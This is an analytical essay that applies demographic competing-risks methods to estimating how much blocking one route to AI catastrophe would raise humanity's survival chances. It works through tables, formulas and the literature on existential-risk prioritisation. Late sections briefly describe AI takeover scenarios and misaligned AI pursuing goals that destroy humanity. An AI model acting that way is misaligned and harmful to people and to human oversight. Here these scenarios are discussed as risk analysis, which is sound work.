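Once researchers specify the copula completely, death records are enough to determine the survival curve for each cause. Applying this formula to the records of the frail and robust population gives the following results:

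| Assumed variance of frailty | Survivors without cancer | Gain from removing cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 7,280 | 1,980 |
| 0.5 | 7,100 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 6,928 | 1,628 |
| 2 | 6,623 | 1,323 |

Every row fits the records exactly, so the calculation cannot identify the correct one. But even strong shared frailty would leave two-thirds of the calculated gain. *A Parametric Approach to Relaxing the Independence Assumption in Relative Survival Analysis* (2021) applies this kind of sensitivity analysis to French breast cancer patients.

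The variance of frailty is hard to judge directly. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, proposed a ratio that is easier to think about. For heart disease, it would be the heart disease death rate among people saved from cancer divided by the rate among people of the same age whom cancer had never threatened. A ratio of 1 gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation, and ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's limits.

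Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lungs. They estimated how many would have escaped a fatal heart attack for 51 months if the other two causes had not existed. The ordinary calculation gave 31%, and Peterson's limits were 17% and 43%. Assuming a ratio between one half and 2 narrowed the range to between 26% and 36%. A doctor may well be able to judge whether a ratio of 2 is plausible, and comparisons of patients' other illnesses, like the one from Dutch death certificates, can help.

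### Using differences between people

Records with more information about each person can sometimes reveal dependence. Suppose an industrial chemical causes cancer but has no effect on the heart. If the two diseases are independent, workers exposed to the chemical will die of heart disease at the same rate as other people their age. If frail people are more prone to both diseases, cancer will kill many of the frail workers early, and the survivors will die of heart disease at a lower rate than other people their age.

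Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds if information of this kind is available, but the conditions are demanding. Honoré and Lleras-Muney objected that they often require characteristics that vary continuously over a wide range, whereas death certificates record categories such as sex, race and marital status. Factors that affect only one disease are also hard to find. Smoking, obesity and heavy drinking, for example, all affect both cancer and heart disease.

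Recent methods still have to assume something in exchange for a more precise answer:

- *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes a method by Hiabu and colleagues that estimates the strength of dependence between two risks. It requires a characteristic that does not affect one risk, another that does not affect the other, and a known family of copulas.
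- *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) notes that Tsiatis's proof makes no assumption about the shape of the survival curves. If researchers assume that each curve follows a suitable formula, the data can reveal the dependence, but a wrong formula may give a wrong answer.
- *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) discusses models in which a common shock can cause two events at the same moment. Records of such coincidences would be evidence of a shared source, but a death certificate that names one underlying cause would not show them.

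Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, make no assumption about dependence and assume only a formula that relates people's characteristics to their chance of surviving one cause to a given date. Peterson's limits are wide for any one group, but the formula has to stay within them for every group at once, which can rule out many possible effects of, say, age or treatment. The method yields a range for each effect instead of a single estimate.

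Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment of competing risks needs a closer analysis of "biological circumstances". For instance, researchers can study living patients to find out whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. Knowledge of mechanisms matters even more for AI catastrophes, because there are no records of such events.

### What experiments can show

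If doctors could cure a randomly chosen half of all cancer patients at the moment the disease would have killed them, they could simply watch how long those people lived. Nobody can run that experiment, but trials of real treatments answer a related question. Young and colleagues analysed a trial that randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to different doses of estrogen or a placebo:

| | High-dose estrogen | Placebo |
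|---|---|---|
| Men in the group | 125 | 127 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 26 | 35 |
| Died of other causes | 63 | 54 |
| Died of any cause | 89 | 89 |

Nine fewer men given estrogen died of prostate cancer, but nine more died of other causes. Some men saved from prostate cancer may have soon died of another cause, or estrogen itself may have caused deaths. Syriopoulou, Mozumder and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation*, estimated that estrogen raised the death rate from other causes by 31%, although the data were also consistent with no increase.

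The trial assigned treatment at random, so it gives a fair comparison of total deaths. Without further assumptions, it cannot show what estrogen would do if prostate cancer were the only danger, because deaths from other causes were not assigned at random. Men who died of heart disease, for example, may have had a higher or lower risk of prostate cancer than the rest.

Counting only deaths from the disease being treated can be badly misleading. As Young and colleagues point out, a drug that instantly killed every patient through heart disease would reduce deaths from prostate cancer to zero.

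### Whether removing a cause is a well-defined intervention

A further difficulty would remain even if researchers knew every latent time. The net risk of prostate cancer assumes, as Young and colleagues put it, that something has "somehow eliminated" all other deaths. To estimate it from data, researchers need three conditions to hold:

- Among men with the same recorded history, those who die of other causes must have had the same future risk of prostate cancer as those who do not.
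- For every such history, some men must escape death from other causes.
- The intervention that eliminates the other deaths must be well defined.

The last condition is a problem because no one knows how to eliminate death from all other causes, and different ways of doing so would have different effects on prostate cancer. Eliminating cancer raises the same problem, since a cure would leave people with a different risk of heart disease than a fall in smoking would. The gain from removing cancer therefore depends on how it is removed.

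Some competing events are easier to prevent than death, but preventing all of them may still make little sense. In a study of hospital-acquired infections, discharge is a competing event because a patient who has gone home can no longer catch an infection in the hospital. A hospital could delay some discharges, but it would not keep every healthy patient from leaving.

Several recent papers argue that researchers should choose the question before the method. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) argues that a well-defined causal question need not involve eliminating every event that cuts observation short. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) concludes that, in studies of how a treatment works, treating competing events as missing data may be justified if researchers want to know what would happen without those events.

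*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes an alternative that does not require eliminating other deaths. Researchers can ask about the part of a treatment's effect that acts through mechanisms that don't influence the competing event. For estrogen, this means imagining a drug that acts on prostate cancer in the same way but does not change the risk of dying from other causes. Chemists might one day make such a drug and test it in a trial, whereas no trial could prevent every other death. But the question makes sense only if estrogen's effects on prostate cancer and on other deaths can be separated, which depends on how estrogen works in the body.

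## From years of life to the probability of an AI catastrophe

Someone saved from cancer will eventually die of something else, so demographers measure the benefit of a cure in years of life. But people saved from one AI catastrophe might never face another, so a more natural measure for AI is the chance of reaching a given date, such as 2100, without a catastrophe.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. A cure for cancer looks almost worthless if we count only survival to 120, because hardly anyone would live that long even with the cure. Its benefit is that it delays death. Blocking one route to AI catastrophe might also only delay a catastrophe, but it prevents one altogether if no other route ever leads to one.

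### The gain from blocking one route

Blocking a route changes whether humanity reaches the horizon only if that route would have struck first and no other route would have struck in the time that remained. The gain in the probability of survival is therefore

$$G_i = F_i\,(1-q_i).$$

Here $F_i$ is the crude probability that route $i$ causes the first catastrophe before the horizon, and $q_i$ is the chance that, in those cases, another route would have caused one before the horizon if route $i$ had been blocked. In the first section's example, removing cancer prevented 787 cancer deaths but left only 638 more people alive after ten years, because heart disease killed the other 149.

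The formula holds whether or not the routes are independent. If they are, we can write the gain in terms of net probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the chance that route $i$ would strike before the horizon if it were the only danger. The chance of escaping every route is the product of all the factors $1-p_j$, and blocking route $i$ removes its factor from the product. The gain is the difference:

$$G_i = \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j) - \prod_{j}(1-p_j) = p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j).$$

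Timing matters a great deal in a life table, but under independence it makes no difference when route $i$ would strike, as long as it would strike before the horizon.

Two illustrative cases show how much the other routes matter. Both have five independent routes, and the net probability of each route is 10% in the first case and 60% in the second.

| Routes blocked | Chance of survival, 10% routes | Points added by the latest block | Chance of survival, 60% routes | Points added by the latest block |
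|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 65.6% | 6.6 | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 72.9% | 7.3 | 6.4% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 81.0% | 8.1 | 16.0% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 40.0% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 60.0 |

Blocking a single route raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points when each route is fairly unlikely to strike, but by only 1.5 points when each is more likely than not to. If the five routes are equally dangerous at every moment, each has a crude probability of 8.2% in the milder case, and blocking it saves humanity in about 80% of the futures in which it would have struck first. In the more dangerous case, the crude probability is 19.8%, but blocking the route saves humanity in only 8% of those futures, because another route strikes in the rest.

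Blocking one of five equally likely, independent routes reduces the probability of catastrophe most when each route has a net probability of 20%. At lower probabilities there is less danger to remove, and at higher ones the other four routes are more likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The proportional gain follows a simpler rule. Blocking route $i$ multiplies the chance of survival by

$$\frac{1}{1-p_i},$$

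which does not depend on the other routes at all. Blocking a 10% route multiplies the chance by 1.11, and blocking a 60% route multiplies it by 2.5, however many other routes there are.

Someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to know the gain in percentage points, because a tiny chance multiplied by 2.5 is still small. Once they have decided to work on AI, they can compare two routes by their multipliers alone, because the remaining routes scale both gains equally.

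### Routes that strike in the same futures

Whether the routes are independent matters as much here as it does for causes of death. Suppose two routes each have a net probability of 30%. They might never lead to catastrophe in the same future, they might be independent, or each might lead to catastrophe in exactly the futures where the other would.

| | Chance of survival, neither blocked | Chance of survival, one blocked | Gain |
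|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same future | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Independent | 49% | 70% | 21 points |
| Always in the same future | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The chance of survival after the block is 70% in every row, because only the other route is left. Dependence between the routes changes the chance of survival before the block. Demographers start from recorded deaths, so they know the chance of survival before a cause is removed, and dependence changes their estimate of survival afterwards.

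In the table, blocking one route achieves nothing only when the total danger is lowest. This limits how far someone can argue both that the total danger is high and that blocking one route is futile. Suppose someone gives five routes a 60% chance each and says that blocking any one of them is futile because they all share one cause. If the routes always occur in the same futures, the chance of survival is 40%, compared with about 1% if the routes are independent. Removing the shared cause would then raise the chance of survival from 40% to 100%.

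The philosopher Toby Ord discussed such combinations in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. He expected "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. The notes also describe a way to test any ranking of risks, which is to see how the conclusions change if the risks are independent, fully correlated or fully anticorrelated. The table applies this test to two routes, and the answer ranges from 30 points to none. That range is too wide for most purposes without some knowledge of how the routes work.

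### How the hazard changes over time

Eliminating a fifth of the hazard adds only 2.2 years to life when the hazard rises by 10% a year, as adult death rates roughly do. Nobody knows whether the hazard from AI will rise, stay level or fall. It could rise as AI systems become more capable and companies give them more responsibility, or fall if researchers learn to control them reliably or governments restrict the most dangerous kinds.

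The chance of surviving to a fixed date depends only on the total hazard up to that date, not on how the hazard changes over time. Those changes do heavily affect what happens afterwards. In the next table, the total hazard over the first 100 years is 1 in every row, and the blocked route makes up a fifth of the hazard throughout.

| Hazard from all routes together | Chance of surviving 100 years | Effect on the average time to catastrophe | Chance that no catastrophe ever happens |
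|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% a year | 36.8% → 44.9% | 2.2 years longer | 0% |
| Stays at 1% a year | 36.8% → 44.9% | 100 years → 125 years | 0% |
| 1% a year for 100 years, then zero | 36.8% → 44.9% | No finite average | 36.8% → 44.9% |

The block adds 8.1 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century in every case. That benefit is permanent if the hazard falls to zero, but if the hazard rises, nearly all of it disappears within about 20 years, as other routes cause a catastrophe in the futures that the block had saved.

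A falling hazard leaves a chance of permanent safety only if it falls fast enough. If it halves each time the elapsed time doubles, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

The argument that curing one disease adds little to life expectancy therefore applies to AI only if the danger from other routes keeps growing or is already very high before the horizon.

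### Background risk

If humanity avoided an AI catastrophe, it would still face pandemics, wars and other dangers in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that estimates of the value of preventing one kind of catastrophe often ignore this background risk. Some philosophers consider such prevention astronomically valuable because an enormous number of people could live in the future, but those people will exist only if humanity also survives the other dangers.

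In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad analysed a simple model that Ord had proposed. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction $r$ in every century, and each century it survives has the same value $v$. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v/r$, counting this century and the expected value of those after it. The gain is therefore $fr \times v/r = fv$, which does not depend on $r$. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The first cut removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.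 In this model, blocking an AI route that accounts for a fifth of this century's total risk is worth a fifth of a century.

A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the background risk is high. Lowering the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The effect is stronger if later centuries are worth more than this one. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of its distance from now, a 10% relative cut is worth 495 times the present century at a risk of 2%, and 4.5 times at a risk of 20%.

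Thorstad also applied the idea to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad added the other risks. If $b$ is the biological risk per century and $r$ is the total, a 1% cut in biological risk in every century adds an expected

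$$10^{12}\times\frac{0.01\,b}{r\,(r-0.01\,b)}$$

years of human life. The total risk enters roughly as a square, because humanity survives to benefit from the cut for about $1/r$ centuries, and each catastrophe avoided saves about $1/r$ centuries more. Raising the total risk from 1% to 20% therefore makes the programme about 400 times less valuable.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated the biological risk in three ways. With one of them, which puts it between 0.005% and 0.014% a century, their own cost per year of life saved was $18 to $50. Thorstad's results for the same estimate were as follows:

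| | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Biological risk falls only in this century | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad put the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. But the cost of reducing biological risk depends as much on the size of that risk as on the background risk. At the highest of the three estimates of biological risk, 0.5% to 2% a century, a cut in every century would cost only $50 to $200 per year of life, even at a total risk of 20%.

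Thorstad concluded that people who stress how high the risk of extinction is may weaken their own case that preventing it is astronomically important.

The main objection is that the risk might be high now but low later. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period and 0.01% a century afterwards. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would have these values:

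| Length of the perilous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| One century | 200 centuries |
| Five centuries | 82 centuries |
| Twenty centuries | 3 centuries |
| Permanent | 0.1 centuries |

The conclusion depends mostly on how long the danger lasts. If it ends within a few centuries, surviving this century leads to a long and safe future. Reducing the risk is then hundreds of times more valuable than in the simple model, and a given relative reduction is worth more when the current risk is higher.

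Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about the same argument, gave one reason to believe the hypothesis: as people become richer, they may spend more and more on not dying, until further safety costs more than it is worth. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán, extends the model to allow other patterns of risk, and reductions in risk that last for different lengths of time. Permanently high risk is therefore only one of many possibilities, and we cannot infer it from the simple model.

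Background risk also matters less to anyone whose main concern is people alive today. Most of them will be dead in a century, so dangers in the twenty-third century won't affect them. An AI catastrophe in 2040 would shorten many of their lives by decades. Thorstad argues against claims that preventing extinction has astronomical value, which leaves open that it is worthwhile for more ordinary reasons.

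### Whether higher risk weakens the incentive to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reached a related conclusion by asking how extinction risk affects people's patience. People have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Economists express this impatience as a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value the further away it is in time.

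In their model, everyone faces a constant chance $m$ of dying in each period, and humanity faces a constant chance $M$ of extinction. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by $(1-M)(1-m)$ for each period of delay, and so treats the two dangers alike. Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by

$$(1-M)(1-m)(1+b),$$

where $b$ is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this reduces to $1-M$. Children can enjoy what their parents did not live to enjoy, but nobody is left to do so after extinction. Extinction risk therefore makes people more impatient even if they care about future generations.

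A benefit 50 years away keeps about 61% of its value if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, but only 8% if the risk is 5% a year. Growiec and Prettner concluded that acknowledging a greater risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, which could make extinction even more likely.

They allowed one exception: people might support a project if they believed it would lower the risk, because that belief would also make them more patient. This exception covers most cases that matter, since few people would pay for prevention they expected to fail. The model also gives discount rates without including prevention as a choice, so the paradox does not follow directly from it.

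In a simple extension, whether the paradox holds depends on how society pays to reduce the risk. Permanently halving a risk of 5% a year raises the average time to extinction from 20 years to 40, while halving a risk of 1% raises it from 100 years to 200. If society pays all at once, the same payment buys 20 extra years at the higher risk and 100 at the lower, so the paradox holds. But if society pays a fixed share of each year's income, and values each year in proportion to the income left, it should be willing to give up to half its income at either level of risk, because halving the risk doubles the expected number of years in both cases. Higher risk means fewer years gained, but also fewer years of payments.

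### Dividing a budget among risks

Work on a route will usually reduce its danger without removing it. If work lowers the net probability of route $i$ by $d$, it multiplies the chance of survival by

$$1+\frac{d}{1-p_i}.$$

The same reduction in percentage points is therefore worth more on a route that is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Jonas Moss applied this to choosing a career in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, using illustrative probabilities of 90% for an AI catastrophe and 10% for a biological one. With these numbers, someone working on biological risk would have to reduce it by nine times as many percentage points as someone working on AI risk to do as much good.

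The same reasoning applies to removing a risk completely. Suppose two independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Removing the smaller lowers the total by 8 points, and removing the larger lowers it by 18, which is 2.25 times as much. For risks of 45% and 90%, removing the larger lowers the total 11 times as much as removing the smaller. For risks of 1% and 2%, the ratio is 2.02, almost exactly the ratio of the risks.

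Ord discussed how risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four readers who spent seven weeks on the appendix's chapter, praised the book's mathematics of combined risks as very solid. The readers were less satisfied with Ord's proposal that, when risks are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which is easier, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. They traced this rule to an article that stated it without a proof.

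"Contribution to the total" is also ambiguous when risks are high. If five independent routes each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99%, but the reductions in total risk from removing each route separately add up to less than 8 percentage points.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out an exact rule for spending on risks and tested whether people follow it. In their model, spending $x_i$ on risk $i$ raises the chance of surviving it from $s_i$ to $s_i + a_i x_i$, where $a_i$ is the increase per unit of spending. The aim is to maximise the product of these chances over all the risks.

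The best division depends on the ratio $s_i/a_i$, which is low for a risk that is dangerous and responds well to money. An extra dollar spent on risk $i$ raises the logarithm of the overall chance of survival by

$$\frac{a_i}{s_i+a_i x_i} = \frac{1}{s_i/a_i + x_i}.$$

The first dollars should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Once spending has raised that risk's $s_i/a_i + x_i$ to the next-lowest ratio, further spending should be split between the two risks, and so on until the budget runs out.

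The best division of a budget can be very uneven. Suppose that the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 20% to 60%, or of surviving another from 60% to 90%. Spending everything on the first gives an overall chance of 36%, while an even split gives 30%. Elga and colleagues gave an example in which a much smaller improvement is the better choice. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 3.2%.

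In their first experiment, in November 2023, Elga and colleagues asked people to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks. For each risk, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would lower that chance. They recruited 1,199 Americans online, of whom 783 completed the task and passed an attention check. Each person solved six of 120 problems.

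In January 2024, two other groups solved the same problems, worded differently. One group saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. The other also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on a risk would multiply the chance of avoiding it, which gave them the information needed to make the best choice. These groups had 797 and 492 valid participants, bringing the total to 2,072.

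Participants spread the money too evenly. They generally spent more on risks that responded well to money, but too little on the risks they were least likely to survive. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule in which spending on a risk rises with its responsiveness and falls as the chance of surviving it rises. The table gives the weight of each factor.

| | Weight on the chance of survival | Weight on responsiveness to money |
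|---|---|---|
| Best possible allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Participants told about the chance of disaster | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Participants told about the chance of avoiding it | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| Participants also told the multiplying factor | 0.40 | 3.31 |

Participants gave responsiveness close to the right weight, but gave the chance of survival about a quarter of its proper weight or less. Showing them the multiplying factor did not help, and seems to have confused many of them, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

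Elga and colleagues suggested that advisers show decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on total risk, instead of listing projects one by one. They also noted that their participants were members of the public and that real projects, unlike those in the experiment, usually bring diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would make an even division less of a mistake.

When Elga described the study on a forum for people interested in effective charity, Vasco Grilo objected that its risks were unrealistically high. In one problem, the chances of disaster were 98%, 91% and 57%, which left a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thought that humanity's chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%. In that case, the overall gain in the chance of survival is almost exactly the sum of the reductions in the separate risks, and a funder can choose the project that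 reduces risk most per dollar. Grilo added that risks of 10% or less are low enough for this shortcut to work.

Elga largely agreed, and noted that Ord had made the same point in Appendix D about risks very close to zero. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, slightly raising the chance of surviving the more dangerous one does 10% more good than raising the other by the same amount. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how well most projects work.

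The result therefore matters only to people who think at least one risk is high. Soares, who put the chance of ruin from AI above 90%, would have to take the product into account, while Grilo could ignore it. A funder does not need the multiplicative rule to choose between routes that each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Small risks can build up when people face them repeatedly. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with 100 rounds. In each round, participants had a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of losing all their earnings and any chance to earn more. They could pay to halve the risk in a given round, and could do so repeatedly. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy. Even at 2.5% a round, someone who never paid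 would have had only an 8% chance of lasting all 100 rounds. The risks in this experiment were within Grilo's limit of 10%, so people make these mistakes even when disaster is not almost certain.

### Crude and net forecasts

To calculate the gain from blocking a route, we need to know whether the forecast for that route is a crude or a net probability. "A 19% chance of catastrophe from this route by 2100" could be a crude probability, with all the other routes still possible, or a net probability, with this route as the only danger. Forecasters often do not specify which they mean.

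Suppose that a forecaster gives 19% for each of five routes. Here are the two readings, assuming in both that the routes are independent and equally dangerous at every moment:

| | Net probabilities | Crude probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe by any route | 65% | 95% |
| Chance of survival, no route blocked | 34.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance of survival, one route blocked | 43.0% | 9.1% |
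| Gain from blocking one route | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |

If the routes are independent, humanity has about a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe when the five numbers are read as net probabilities, but a one-in-twenty chance when they are read as crude probabilities. Blocking a route raises that chance by twice as much on the net reading. Without independence, the gain could be anything from zero to 19 percentage points on either reading.

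Addition can sometimes distinguish the two readings. Crude probabilities must add up to the total risk, so forecasts that add up to more than 100% cannot be crude. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are harder to classify. They include about 10% for unaligned AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 3% for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 2% for other such dangers. His total is one in six, or about 17%. Fodor (2020) described the AI figure as ten of those seventeen percentage points, which treats it as crude. But Ord's separate figures add up to about 19%. If they are net probabilities for independent risks, the total should be about 18%, and positive dependence would lower it further. Ord's total therefore fits the net reading slightly better, but he rounded the figures and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so the sums don't establish which reading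 is correct.

A forecast may also leave unclear which events belong to the route. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that Ord's 10% might cover:

- AI systems that do not try to do what their operators want
- systems that try but make disastrous mistakes
- systems that obey a malicious operator
- systems that follow the values people think they hold instead of better ones
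- systems that cause harm indirectly, for example by making nuclear war more likely

Ord mentioned several of these but did not say which ones the estimate included. If it covers only the first, blocking that route removes the whole 10% but leaves further AI risk that the estimate did not count. If it covers all five, blocking the first route removes only part of the 10%.

Demographers cannot tell from death records whether causes of death are dependent, but they can use the records to correct their crude probabilities. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no such records. A commenter on Aird's essay pointed out that Ord's estimates concern too few events, too far in the future, for anyone to test whether such forecasts tend to be right. Researchers could test the same forecaster on other questions, but they would have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes.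 The four critics of *The Precipice* knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

Smaller accidents are a poor guide to the probability of an AI catastrophe. titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to show a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe current systems instead of the future ones people worry about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of AI existential risk at all.

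Even someone who accepts that argument can use the formulas in reverse to find what must be true for a claim to hold. For example, blocking one of five equal and independent routes raises the chance of survival by less than two percentage points only if each route has a net probability above about 57% or below about 2%. Anyone who claims that the gain would be that small must therefore believe that catastrophe is almost certain, that it is unlikely, or that the routes are not independent.

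## The argument that blocking one AI route achieves little, premise by premise

Suppose researchers made it impossible for anyone to build a biological weapon with the help of AI. Someone who doubts that this would make humanity much safer could argue as follows:

1. Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by several routes.
2. Each route is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself.
3. Blocking one route leaves the others as dangerous as before.
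4. The others would probably cause a catastrophe before the horizon.
5. So blocking one route changes the outcome little.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Soares's list of things that must go right supports the premise that humanity could fail in many ways, but Soares did not conclude that work on any single problem is pointless.

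### Whether the routes are separate

Soares lists many requirements. Some leading organisation must know how to use AGI to keep others from destroying the world, and must have time to build and align its own system. Its researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an AGI to study. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the team must not split up or leak its technology.

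These are all ways to fail at the single task of building AGI whose goals do not conflict with human survival. Soares's estimate of more than 90% covers only the danger from that failure, usually called misalignment. It leaves out deliberate misuse, which he expected to be much more manageable if humanity got through everything else.

The number of routes therefore depends on how finely we divide the danger. Suppose misalignment has a net probability of 90%, misuse has a net probability of 20%, and the two are independent. Humanity then has an 8% chance of avoiding both. Blocking misuse raises that chance to 10%, while blocking misalignment raises it to 80%. If we instead split misalignment into twenty possible failures, preventing any one of them may raise the chance only slightly, because each is a small part of the danger. Demographers face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat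 cancer as one disease or many.

Soares also noted that some items on the list can substitute for others. A good enough technical solution might make it less important for companies to cooperate or for a team to work well together.

One objection is that multiplying many modest chances exaggerates the danger, because a society that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others. Soares agreed that the problems are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. However many problems there are, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that Soares is wrong about that competence. Soares thought this chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests.

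To see the effect of such a shared factor, suppose that humanity must solve ten problems and has a 10% chance of being competent. A competent humanity solves each problem with 95% probability and an incompetent one with 50% probability, independently of the others.

| | Chance of solving all ten problems |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.1% |
| One problem is certain to be solved | 6.5% |
| The chance of being competent rises from 10% to 20% | 12.1% |

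Each problem has a 54.5% chance of being solved overall. If the problems were independent, the chance of solving all ten would be only 0.2%, far below the true 6.1%. Solving one problem in advance still adds less than half a percentage point, because an incompetent humanity will probably fail at least one of the other nine. Making humanity more competent adds about fifteen times as much.

One commenter on Soares's essay drew that conclusion and suggested that people work on making humanity better at everything that affects AGI. It is unclear whether they can, and Soares doubted that even a severe shock would make governments sensible about AI.

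Competence also may not be a single quantity. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that scientists developed vaccines with unprecedented speed in the same pandemic. If humanity can be excellent at developing vaccines and poor at setting testing policy, it may also be good at some parts of AI safety and bad at others. The ten problems would then be closer to independent, and a general improvement in competence would be harder to define, let alone achieve.

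### Whether one route is enough

Nuclear war would be a catastrophe even without a pandemic. Some AI routes can also cause a catastrophe on their own, but others may do so only in combination.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

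Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2035. AI-generated fakes have made it nearly impossible to tell real events from invented ones. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading algorithms destabilise markets. People no longer trust the media or public institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. None of the earlier problems would have destroyed civilisation alone, but together they leave society unable to withstand the attack.

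If catastrophe requires several disruptions, preventing one can be much more useful than the original argument implies. Suppose there are five possible disruptions, each with an independent 60% chance of happening. The value of preventing one depends on how many it takes to cause a collapse:

| Disruptions needed for a collapse | Chance of collapse | Chance after preventing one disruption | Reduction |
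|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 9.2 points |
| 3 | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 33.7% | 13.0% | 20.7 points |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0% | 7.8 points |

If any one of the five disruptions is enough to cause a collapse, preventing one of them barely reduces the danger. If a collapse takes three, preventing one reduces the danger more than thirteen times as much, and if it takes all five, preventing any one eliminates the danger.

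This is a good reason to doubt that every route is sufficient, but it does not show that all work on a single problem achieves much. Nobody knows how many disruptions society could withstand. The disruptions would probably not be independent, since Kasirzadeh expects each to worsen others through feedback between the economy, politics and technology. The story also shows only that such a sequence is conceivable. Kasirzadeh treats the two kinds of catastrophe as complementary, so a society that avoided slow decline could still suffer a sudden AI takeover.

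Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four layers of safety:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI system that does have such goals.

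Humanity survives if any one layer works. Soares's list has the opposite structure, since a single failure can be fatal however well everything else goes.

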